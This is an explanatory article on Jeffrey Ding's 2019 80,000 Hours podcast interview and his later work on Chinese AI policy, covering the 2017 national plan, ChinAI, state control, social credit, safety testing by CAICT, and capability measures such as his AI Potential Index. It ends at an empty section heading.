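# Jeffrey Ding's 80,000 Hours Podcast interview on China's AI ambitions

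## The episode, the report and the newsletter

Episode 69 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview with Jeffrey Ding about China's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and how Western observers misread it. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, recorded it in October 2019 at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that came out of the same movement, advises people on using their careers to tackle what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the recording, with a transcript, on 6 February 2020 as *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong about both*.

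The episode lasts a little over 97 minutes. The interview takes up 75 of them, with the last 21 on careers, and covers many topics quickly, including analogies for AI, computer chips, Huawei and Taiwan. A 21-minute extract follows from "Re-deciphering China's AI Dream", a talk Ding gave at the same conference. The talk is a better starting point for anyone who wants the argument in order, because in it Ding goes back over a report he had published eighteen months earlier and explains which parts he had come to think were wrong.

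At the time, Ding was a doctoral student at Oxford and lead China researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, studied economics, spent a semester at Peking University, and worked for the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council. After his doctorate, he held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford. He is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, according to *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, a summer 2026 issue of his newsletter. In his book on technology and the rise of great powers, he argues that a state's ability to spread a new technology across its economy matters more than whether it introduced the technology first, according to GovAI's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers with Jeffrey Ding* (2024).

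### The 2017 plan

Most of the episode refers back to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan set goals for three dates. Ding (2018) translated these goals in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* as follows.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry, gross output | AI-related industries, gross output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | over RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | over RMB 1 trillion |
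| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | over RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | over RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | over RMB 10 trillion |

Gross output means everything an industry sells, whether to final users or to other industries. Some English-language reports called it "market size", which is a different quantity. The line between "core" and "related" industries is vaguer. Based on another Chinese plan of the period, Ding took the core to be general-purpose work such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, and the related industries to be those that build AI into particular products, such as cars, wearable devices and robots. Nobody can check the targets very strictly, because so much depends on where an official draws that line.

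The targets were ambitious by any definition. The market research firm iiMedia put the gross output of China's AI industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about 15 billion in 2017, so the first target required a tenfold increase in three years. Ding cautioned that the State Council may have started from a different estimate.

Readers abroad noticed the last row of the table most. The Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) repeats a typical description, in which China sets out to become "the leading AI power by 2030". Many Western observers saw a rising rival with a target date, a budget and a stated wish to be first in a technology with military uses. They concluded that their own governments lacked a proper AI strategy and had to catch up with China's.

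Some commentators called China's advances a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans they had fallen behind. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan had already called that victory a Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu peaked for the year right after the match, and within weeks military scholars held a workshop on what the result meant for command and decision-making. When AlphaGo later played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, the government stopped the country's media from covering the match.

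Each side took the other's achievement as proof that it was behind. Ding told Wiblin that Chinese strategists of the time believed they were trailing the United States, where the Obama White House had published three AI papers, and Japan, which they regarded as a robot superpower. The 2017 plan's drafters saw it as a response, even if foreign readers took it as the start of a contest.

### Four myths and two readings

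Ding's report came out in March 2018, eight months after the plan. He based it on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures he collected about Chinese and American capabilities, and conversations with people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. In each of its four parts, Ding disputes one common belief, and he lists these beliefs in a table of myths and realities.

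The part on context compares the 2017 plan with earlier Chinese technology plans and with other countries' AI strategies, to counter the myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. The part on components covers ways China promotes AI, such as funding, talent programmes and support for chipmakers, to counter the myth that its approach is top-down and monolithic. In the part on capabilities, Ding builds a rough score, the AI Potential Index, to counter the myth that China is winning an AI arms race. The last part, on consequences, covers safety, military power, the economy and social control, and counters the myth that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety.

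The four myths share a single coherent picture. In this picture, the leadership in Beijing decides that China will lead the world in AI, and ministries, companies and universities carry out the decision. China's size, data and state funding give the effort a fair chance of success. On this view, the United States is in a race whether it wants to be or not, and sharing technology or research with Chinese partners helps a competitor.

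Ding objected that this picture treats "AI" and "China" as if each were a single thing, though he did not deny the ambition or the resources behind it. AI covers everything from basic software to smart speakers, and a country can lead in one layer and trail in another. He called ignoring this the technology abstraction problem. The China abstraction problem was his name for overlooking the ministries, local governments and firms within the country, whose interests often conflict. In the talk he added a third complaint, about techno-nationalism, the set of beliefs that technology drives rivalry between states, that a state needs technological autonomy, and that the nation is the right unit for technology policy. He thought each belief was reasonable up to a point but easy to distort. He included himself in the criticism because his own index had reduced a whole country's AI to one number.

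### ChinAI

Much of the evidence for these corrections came from ChinAI, the newsletter of translations that Ding started in 2018. By the time of the London talk, he had more than 70 issues to draw on, according to the note accompanying *Re-deciphering China's AI dream*. Ding's premise, stated in the description of the *ChinAI Newsletter*, is that foreign journalists and China specialists have useful things to offer, but the people who know most about many questions in Chinese AI are Chinese and are already writing about them in Chinese.

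Few people outside China read them. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), Ding wrote that when DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, or the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li wrote an opinion piece, Chinese outlets published a translation and an analysis within a day or two. Very little information went the other way that quickly. The imbalance remained six years later. Ding said on the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Chinese tech accounts he followed put each new development at the big American labs on their front pages, and that most of China's top AI developers were fluent in English, while American developers rarely knew Chinese.

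The imbalance helps explain how the myths lasted. A claim such as "nobody in China talks about AI safety" is easy to refute for people who read Chinese computing journals but very hard for others.

Ding translates articles by running them through Google Translate and then correcting the draft line by line. Idioms give him the most trouble, and he looks them up in a dictionary app called Pleco. When Wiblin asked whether he was fluent in Mandarin, he joked that he was fluent in the sense that he could put things into Google Translate and fix them afterwards. In the summer of 2016, while working at the US embassy in Senegal, he noticed that machine translation of both French and Chinese had suddenly become much better. He attributed this to Google's switch to neural networks, and in 2019 he was not sure that the output had improved much since.

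By July 2019, Fortune (2019) was describing the newsletter as widely read among experts on China and AI. It passed 10,000 subscribers around its fourth birthday in 2022, when ChinAI reported just over 180 paying subscribers. Payments are tips, since everyone gets the same content. In that issue, Ding remarked that newsletters with a single dominant voice can do harm if they grow too big. The archive of the *ChinAI Newsletter* lists twelve issues between early March and the start of June 2026, close to one a week, on subjects including DeepSeek's V4 model, AI surveillance in Chinese universities and a government-affiliated institute's safety evaluations. Issue 365 followed that summer.

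### Advice for would-be China specialists

A year or two before the interview, 80,000 Hours had recommended "China specialist" as a career, but Wiblin admitted that it had failed to tell interested readers what to do next. Ding's first piece of advice was to decide early whether to learn Mandarin. He said people who already have some of the language, or who enjoy learning languages, should put as much into it as they can, especially if they want to follow technology. About 60 per cent of his own reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. He compared following China through foreign coverage to learning about Silicon Valley from *Der Spiegel*, which may have a few good people there, but which nobody who could read the American press would rely on. Foreign correspondents in China get stories that the censored domestic media cannot run, but there are too few of them to cover the field.

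He had also seen people do well without the language, by reading the best English-language analysis and drawing it together.

His second point was that China makes a poor subject on its own. A specialist also needs to know something about Russia, Southeast Asia and the United States, as well as the general scholarship on their speciality. Ding's example was the "industrial internet", China's effort to connect factory machines so they can exchange data. He saw why it might matter by reading about American machine tools in the nineteenth century. That breadth requires a narrow topic. He could not cover everything, so he had kept out of the debates about Hong Kong, where he used to work.

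He suggested that people looking for a gap to fill could copy ChinAI in other fields, such as Chinese foreign policy or cybersecurity, or study how the Chinese public, rather than the state, thinks about technology. He was wary of offering his own career as a model, since it had gone from school debating through a master's degree on Chinese policy in Africa to a student AI group and an internship for which Mandarin happened to be an advantage. His Chinese ancestry had both helped and hindered him. Some people assumed he had special insight, while generals at briefings had joked that the Chinese influence campaign had come to see them in person.

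### Can machine translation replace the Mandarin?

In the careers section, Ding suggested that knowing Chinese might soon matter less. Machine translation was already good, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group with which he was affiliated, was trying to build a pipeline to translate large numbers of Chinese documents. Ding could imagine an analyst who knew no Mandarin reading everything worthwhile in English, then requesting a translation of a particular Chinese text and working from that.

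About half of that has come true. In April 2025 the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast asked Ding whether AI could multiply his output ten or a hundred times. Ding said he hoped so. He called machine translation one of the biggest improvements to his work and still began every piece in Google Translate. But he said that translating, analysing and annotating a text was only about half of the job, and the other half was finding something worth translating. That meant going through accounts on the messaging app WeChat, seeing what colleagues in China were arguing about in group chats, and learning which sources were reliable. He called this the hardest part, and it slowed down the newsletter's other contributors too. The analyst he had imagined in 2019 already knows which document to ask for, but in practice that knowledge comes largely from reading Chinese.

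Ding named CSET's Scout as an early prototype of a tool that automates part of the search as well as the translation. Scout was still running in the summer of 2026, when ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) listed some of its finds, including a draft government policy on training data and a plan for AI in schools, both in CSET translations. The list appeared under the heading of editors' picks, so people were still making some of the choices. Ding left open how far AI could develop a useful taste of its own.

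The translations can mislead a reader who cannot check them. In 2024 ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* presented an essay by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from an English research abstract. The sentence said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later, which in academic English means that the evidence does not support the claim. Both systems produced smooth Chinese saying that such evidence existed, with some limits. Newer systems may well get that sentence right. It is hard to say how much better they are in general because, as *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) points out, language models have had little systematic testing as translators, and grading by human experts is too slow to keep up with new models.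 An analyst without Mandarin can now read far more Chinese material than in 2019, but has no independent way to catch an error that reads well.

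## Who decides Chinese AI policy, and whether AI safety is debated there

Ding's own report contains much of the evidence for the view that Beijing directs Chinese AI from the centre. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to its existing list of fifteen national science and technology megaprojects. Earlier megaprojects had brought large grants and tax credits for research, and Ding expected the same for AI. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu to lead a national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice technology.

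The state also invested in the industry and had people inside its firms. Local governments and state-owned companies had set up "government guidance funds" to invest public money, and these had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups. Their fundraising target for 2016 was RMB 3.3 trillion, 50 per cent more than private venture funds raised that year. More than 35 technology companies, including Baidu, had formed Communist Party committees, which check that a company's operations serve the party's objectives. Regulators were discussing "special management shares", stakes of about 1 per cent that would give officials a board seat and the right to monitor content on a company's platforms. Civil-military fusion, the policy of sharing technology and expertise between civilian bodies and the armed forces, also linked the industry to the state. Li Deyi, the director of the Chinese Association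 for Artificial Intelligence, was also a major general.

On this evidence, Beijing would rarely need to issue an order, because a company that has a party committee, takes state money and hopes to be the next national champion can work out what the government wants and do it.

Some of these tools were weaker than they looked. None of the 911 guidance funds had yet sold a stake at a profit. Critics thought some of the megaprojects merely repackaged existing programmes.

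### Ministries, cities and firms

Ding accepted that the central government guides the field, but many bodies hold these tools, and some had acted before the 2017 plan was published. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. In 2016, a State Council document ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for strategic industries, and ministries issued a three-year AI plan and a robotics plan. The megaproject model dates from a 2006 national science plan.

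These earlier plans show that China was already pursuing AI before 2017. They are weaker evidence against central direction, since most of them came from the central government. Tianjin's fund is better evidence against it, although city officials may have moved early because they knew what Beijing was about to ask for.

Ding's account of the ministries is more persuasive. The three-year plan of 2016 gave four agencies the job of developing the AI industry:

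- the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration

The 2017 plan then put its implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspected the science ministry of trying to claim authority at its rivals' expense. When the office opened four months later, it had 15 member agencies, and the announcement named the NDRC alongside the science ministry. In December the industry ministry published its own action plan. The 2006 science plan had also caused conflict. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers worked on it, and the quarrel between scientists and bureaucrats grew so bitter that prominent Chinese scientists attacked the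 draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

Ding also cited signs that Chinese planners took cues from the United States, which they thought was ahead. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology, and the Chinese military responded by investing more in AI. Some analysts saw similarities between the 2017 plan and the Obama administration's AI reports. Ding warned that outsiders may too readily assume that others react as they would. This evidence also bears more on why China acted than on who controls its policy, because a government can copy a rival and still command its own ministries.

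### Lenovo's vote

In the London talk, Ding illustrated the China abstraction problem with a vote on a technical standard for 5G mobile networks. He said that Lenovo, a Chinese company, had sided with the American firm Qualcomm on "polar coding" and had to apologise when the news came out. The example is a good one, but he mixed up the technologies. Huawei, Lenovo's Chinese rival, was the company promoting polar code.

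Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so a transmitter adds extra bits that the receiver can use to repair the message. In 2016 the industry body 3GPP had to choose an error-correction method for each of two 5G channels, the data channel, which carries users' traffic, and the control channel, which carries the short messages that manage the connection. Qualcomm led support for LDPC (low-density parity-check) code. According to TechNode (2018), Lenovo voted for LDPC on the data channel, and LDPC won. Only Huawei voted for another method, polar code, alone, while most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of the two. In November, Lenovo voted for polar code on the control channel, and polar code won.

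China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises a slightly different account from Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, who said that many other Chinese firms had also backed LDPC. On either account, Chinese companies split along technical and commercial lines, and nobody in Beijing made them vote together.

The votes drew little notice until May 2018, when posts and news stories accused Lenovo of selling out the country. Washington had recently banned American firms from selling components to ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded with a defiant open letter saying that there had been no problem with Lenovo's voting, that Huawei's founder had no complaint, and that the company would not tolerate doubts about its loyalty. Nearly 100 Chinese companies and founders took Lenovo's side, including Alibaba's Jack Ma and Baidu's Robin Li, according to Sixth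 Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*.

The row complicates Ding's lesson a little. Liu said that in the second vote Lenovo had considered the country's overall industrial development and chosen polar code, even though it had done little technical work on it. That may have been Lenovo's reasoning in 2016, or Liu may have said it in 2018 because it was prudent. Either way, Lenovo had to answer to a patriotic public as well as to its shareholders, and such pressure can bring companies into line without instruction from a ministry.

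### The Manus order

The Manus case now provides better evidence of what the central government can stop. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out complex tasks on its own. The company grew out of businesses registered in Beijing, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, and announced that December that it was joining Meta, the owner of Facebook. On 27 April 2026, the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-sentence notice that gave no reasons. Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the Manus website already described the company as part of Meta, so the NDRC was apparently undoing a finished deal. In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that Manus had cancelled the sale.

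At about the same time, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Miami Herald, the NDRC and other agencies also told the start-ups Moonshot AI and Stepfun to refuse American capital unless they had explicit approval, and regulators decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The order blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus is strong evidence of central control, since it reached a company that had already left China. But Manus had moved abroad, found a buyer and apparently closed the sale before any agency stopped it. The commerce ministry started the review in January and talked about export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that many lawyers expected an export-control case, but the authorities used the security review of foreign investment, which the NDRC and the commerce ministry run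 together. They had never publicly used it before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The rules apply to deals on Chinese territory, which Manus had left, and Trivium could not see how officials would enforce the order against two companies outside China. The agencies seem to have agreed to stop the deal first and then looked for a legal way to do it.

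The government also has more influence than its public bans show. Geopolitechs explains that companies often sound out regulators while still designing a deal, and drop it if the risk looks too high.

Steering an industry is harder than blocking a deal, and the Chinese government's record at it is mixed. ETO's summaries of Chinese news from the summer of 2026 include a reported plan to spend RMB 2 trillion on national computing infrastructure, 80 per cent of it from domestic suppliers. In the same month, however, large Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, raised RMB 50 billion, partly from the state, but its founder kept full voting control. Local governments and companies had gamed the permit system for one type of semiconductor, which left a glut of low-end products and a shortage of better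 ones.

The "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI in existing sectors, will test the government's ability to steer AI more than Manus did, because it relies on more people to carry it out. Its plan for AI in education, for example, depends on schools and local officials.

RAND, an American research organisation, concludes that the party-state has overhauled institutions, finance and corporate governance to direct resources to priority industries. It credits the system with impressive gains, but warns that centralisation may suppress the local experiments behind earlier gains. Ding was right that China is not a single actor, as the examples from 2026 show. But in 2018 he described a central government that was still exploring ways to influence large technology companies. It has since shown that it can reverse one company's biggest decision.

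### Social credit and surveillance

Western observers most often imagine a single, unified system when they think of social credit. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that it was a very low-tech collection of blacklists and credit scoring that did not use machine learning, whatever officials said about their plans. He cited Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who thought Western observers were projecting their worst fears onto the system and then reporting them as fact.

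Ding's own report had contained a version of the same story, describing a planned system that would "constantly monitor and evaluate the activities of each Chinese citizen" and rank everyone by trustworthiness, with effects on mortgages, jobs and children's school places. He did note that national implementation was at an early stage. Still, the 2019 correction also applied to his report, though he did not say so.

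Later research supports the correction. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a 2021 report by the Berlin institute MERICS, found that social credit was the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring systems. It also found that the official system still excluded private technology firms, and that Alibaba and others ran their own ratings. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI of work by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes a set of experiments by different agencies, including blacklists for serious legal violations, a state-run register of financial credit reports, and commercial scores.

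Some authorities do score people, however, and even low-tech schemes can do harm. In the scheme that Liu and Rona-Tas studied, city residents and government staff had better access to rewards, while rural residents faced more penalties.

China had still not passed a national law on social credit in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. New NDRC rules took effect in April 2026 on how companies can get negative records removed from public databases, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS.

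Ding said that the kind of automated surveillance people fear from social credit has developed mainly in policing. He raised this himself so that listeners would not conclude that China was no different from anywhere else. He cited a *New York Times* report on neighbourhood cameras in Xinjiang and other provinces, whose software counts the faces it classifies as Uighur and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold within a certain time. He said such a system would meet strong resistance in other countries, but China has little civil society to resist it. Public debate about privacy there is mostly about companies that leak customers' financial data. Wiblin suggested that American agencies may have similar technical abilities but that people have more reason to trust them not to abuse that power. Ding largely agreed, because whistleblowers and campaigners can push back.

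The ambitions have grown since then. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that over the previous year, state and private institutions across China had proposed systems that combine street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social-service reports, and use AI models to predict where police will be needed. Patents and proposals do not prove that such systems are running or that they work, but they suggest that Ding's reassurance about social credit should not extend to AI and social control in general.

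### What Chinese authors wrote about AI safety

Censorship also limits what people in China can write about the dangers of AI. Ding told Wiblin that they could not discuss the ethics of using facial recognition against ethnic minorities but wrote freely about other risks, including the most speculative ones.

Ding's main evidence that AI safety is debated in China was a 500-page book from November 2017 by Tencent's research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. One chapter goes through the Asilomar principles, guidelines for beneficial AI that researchers drew up in California earlier that year, and calls for "strong regulations" on AI. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a major AI laboratory at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's journal that researchers should not touch "strong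 AI", AI with general abilities like a person's, under any circumstances. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote about the long-term danger of superintelligence. Legal scholars disagreed at a seminar to launch the book. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry about it too much, while another scholar wanted to deal with the problems in advance.

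The report's own figures on international participation look much worse:

| Activity | Total | At Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees at the 2017 Asilomar conference | over 150 | 1 |
| Researchers with Future of Life Institute safety funding | 37 | 0 |
| AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's letter against autonomous weapons | 3,462 | 3 |

The one attendee at Asilomar was Andrew Ng, who soon left Baidu. All three signatories of the letter worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so none were at a mainland institution.

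These numbers measure how few Chinese researchers took part in projects run by a Western organisation, not what people were discussing in Chinese. Ding's texts are evidence of what they were discussing, and they refute the claim that there was "little to no discussion", but they don't show that the discussion was large or influential. Ding conceded that it was less mature than in Britain or the United States. Tencent and CAICT also had mixed motives, since their book presented leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to seize "the strategic high ground".

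### Tests and binding rules

Eight years later, CAICT is testing models as well as writing about them. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. For the 2026 round, it invited Chinese developers to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the programme and some earlier findings. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as do the tests, so Ding translates it as "safety/security".

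In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of how safely 15 AI models handle coding work. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

| Risk rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT, an institute under a Chinese ministry, published ratings that classed 11 of 15 leading domestic models as medium or high risk. Its later research report contains other unflattering results. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6 per cent of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. Another Chinese model, which CAICT did not name, produced 200 per cent more harmful output when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. Separately, researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random garbled text,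 could make R1 reason endlessly.

These are real tests that some models fail, which is far more than Ding could point to in 2018. But they put little pressure on developers, because companies choose whether to enter and CAICT reports most results without names, so customers often cannot tell which model did badly. The published findings that Ding picked out are about insecure code, harmful content and malfunctions, not the loss of control over very capable systems that worried Zhou and Zhao. The 2026 round includes an assessment of "AI coding autonomy" that may be more relevant to that worry.

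The legal duties on developers of the most advanced models are also light. In an interview that ChinAI summarised, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Zhang also described how experts had shaped amendments to China's rules on generative AI, so expert debate sometimes influences the law. A draft regulation that CSET translated in 2025 would go further by requiring ethics reviews of AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion.

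Analysts warned in Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) that Chinese AI regulation was increasingly about using the technology for both purposes. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reported that Chinese models still reflected political and ideological restrictions. Developers in China therefore face firm limits on what a model may say about politics, but much looser requirements to test it for catastrophic risks.

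Under the 2017 plan, China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with an initial ability to assess and control security risks. The rules on generative AI and CAICT's tests partly meet these goals. Control of security risks is the least developed part because it still depends heavily on developers' goodwill.

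## How capable Chinese AI is, and how to measure it

In early 2018, people who thought China was ahead in AI, or soon would be, could cite several figures. Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11.3 per cent the year before, while American companies received 38 per cent. In 2014 China had passed the United States in AI-related patents and in articles on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. It also had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, only nine fewer than the United States.

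The other common argument was about data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and Chinese internet companies had a huge home market, fairly lax privacy rules and no competition from Facebook or Google, which the government had blocked. One consultancy expected China to hold 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI, and thought China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere.

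Ding gave all of these figures in his own report. He disputed the conclusion by setting them beside measures on which China was behind.

### The AI Potential Index

Ding divided AI capability into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he found one or more measurable proxies and calculated each country's share of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy | China (%) | US (%) |
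|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| Hardware | Financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| Commercial | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
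| Commercial | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four results:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 ≈ 17
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 ≈ 33

That is the whole basis for the claim that China's AI capabilities were "about half" of America's. Because of the double averaging, mobile users make up a quarter of each country's score, while the start-up funding that impressed observers makes up a twelfth.

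Ding then used the index to test Qi Lu's argument. Suppose data matters *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. The two countries draw level when:

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.2. Ding wrote "over four times" in his report because he calculated the ratio indirectly. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and found that *x* was about 2.29. Since both factors were more than two, he concluded that data had to matter over four times as much. The exact ratio is *x* squared, or about 5.2, so his figures support a slightly stronger claim than he made.

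The calculation shows how big a claim Qi Lu is making, but it does not refute him. AI experts who answered a 2016 survey disagreed widely about how much each input mattered, and someone could believe that data matters six times as much as chips. The calculation also assumes that mobile users are a fair measure of data, and Ding chose them only because he could not find a figure for America's share of the world's data.

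### Why Ding gave up on a single score

Ding's colleagues at GovAI had debated whether to publish the index. By the time of the interview, he regretted its form. He said the number of mobile users does not meaningfully affect which country gets a head start on self-driving cars. In the talk, he showed the audience the index and told them it was not a good approximation. He had meant it to give a rough idea of what a country could do if it put all its resources into building advanced AI, which no country was doing.

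Ding also thought people overrated China's data advantage. Wiblin recalled joking with an earlier guest, Helen Toner, that data from WeChat users might help the Chinese army make excellent product recommendations to Americans. Ding said people confused an advantage in social control with an economic one. An authoritarian government with a lot of data on faces and messages may get better at controlling its population, but he doubted that better face recognition would do much for the economy. He expected larger gains from manufacturing, transport and logistics. The data on faces was also less one-sided than it looked. Vanian (2019) wrote in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* that people often cited China's database of over a billion facial images but rarely mentioned the FBI's, which had over 640 million.

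Later evidence suggests that owning data is very different from using it. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* quotes a paper by Ran Guo on China's policy of letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts, which took effect in January 2024. In a survey that Guo cites, only 199 listed companies reported any data assets that year, worth $309 million in total. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which use data well, often found the paperwork too burdensome.

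The index was Ding's best example of the technology abstraction problem. He also cited a proposed US Commerce Department rule on exports of emerging technologies. Its 14 categories listed AI separately from robotics and advanced surveillance, though both use AI. The AI category itself ranged from branches of mathematics to particular kinds of hardware.

Ding got a second try in June 2019, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked him to assess China's national AI capabilities. This time he gave no overall score. The summary of CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI* lists the three ways he divided the subject: by scientific inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry, and by field. The layers were:

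- **foundation**, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the open-source software that developers use to build AI systems
- **technology**, the algorithms that firms license to others
- **application**, finished products such as smart speakers

American companies had developed 66 per cent of open-source AI software, according to a white paper Ding cited. He thought this gave them a strategic advantage, because programmers get used to a company's tools, improve them for free and then want to work there.

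Capability also varies by field across the layers. A Chinese firm will probably be better at processing Chinese than an American one, but that is weak evidence of its ability in English, and weaker still of its ability in machine vision. Measures of inputs and outputs need similar care. Ding told Vanian that researchers outside China cited American patents and papers more often than Chinese ones, so China's lead in numbers might hide lower quality. Counts of AI workers were also unreliable because there was no standard definition and some of the people counted had only technical certificates.

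Ding concluded in the testimony that China was not poised to overtake the United States. His method is more accurate than the index but less convenient, because it gives a government that wants to know who is ahead a grid, and someone still has to decide which cells matter most.

### Chips and computing power

Hardware was China's weakest driver in the index. Four of America's top ten chipmakers specialised in GPUs, the processors best suited to training AI, but none of China's top ten did. Chinese factories met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand for integrated circuits.

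Wiblin asked how a country so good at manufacturing had fallen so far behind in chipmaking. Ding said China had been trying to catch up for about 40 years. During the Cultural Revolution, the authorities had removed a generation of scientists and technicians from their jobs and made some of them clean toilets, so they could not train the next generation. Chipmaking also favors incumbents such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, because a firm that leads in one generation of chips learns what it needs for the next. Chip factories cost billions and take years to pay off, so a few bad decisions by planners are very expensive.

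Ding was less sure about the future. He suggested that a country with enough money might be able to buy as much compute as it wanted, and that progress in chips might be slowing. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Ding thought 7-nanometre chips might not be much better than 15-nanometre ones, which would give Chinese firms a chance to catch up.

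The first suggestion has become much harder to defend. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Money still helps, and large Chinese firms were buying export-controlled Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026, but the supply now depends on American policy as well as price.

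The second was wrong, or at least too early. By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making seven-nanometre phone chips for Huawei, but TSMC was already making three-nanometre chips. The difference probably matters, because Chinese companies go to great trouble to get Nvidia's products.

ChinAI describes four young Chinese GPU makers, including Moore Threads and Muxi, that have been listing on the stock market one after another. They are competing with Nvidia's 4090, which Chinese companies use to run finished models, rather than with the chips used to train the most advanced ones. If they succeed, Chinese users will be able to run AI more easily, but developers of the largest models will still be short of the hardware they need most.

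In 2019, Ding found it consoling that outsiders could at least track how much compute a country had. That is difficult when companies exaggerate. ChinAI describes one scheme in which cloud providers split a computing project, and a firm that did 20 per cent of the work reported all of the revenue. Other listed companies announced computing businesses they never meant to build, because the news raised their share price.

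### The gap in 2026

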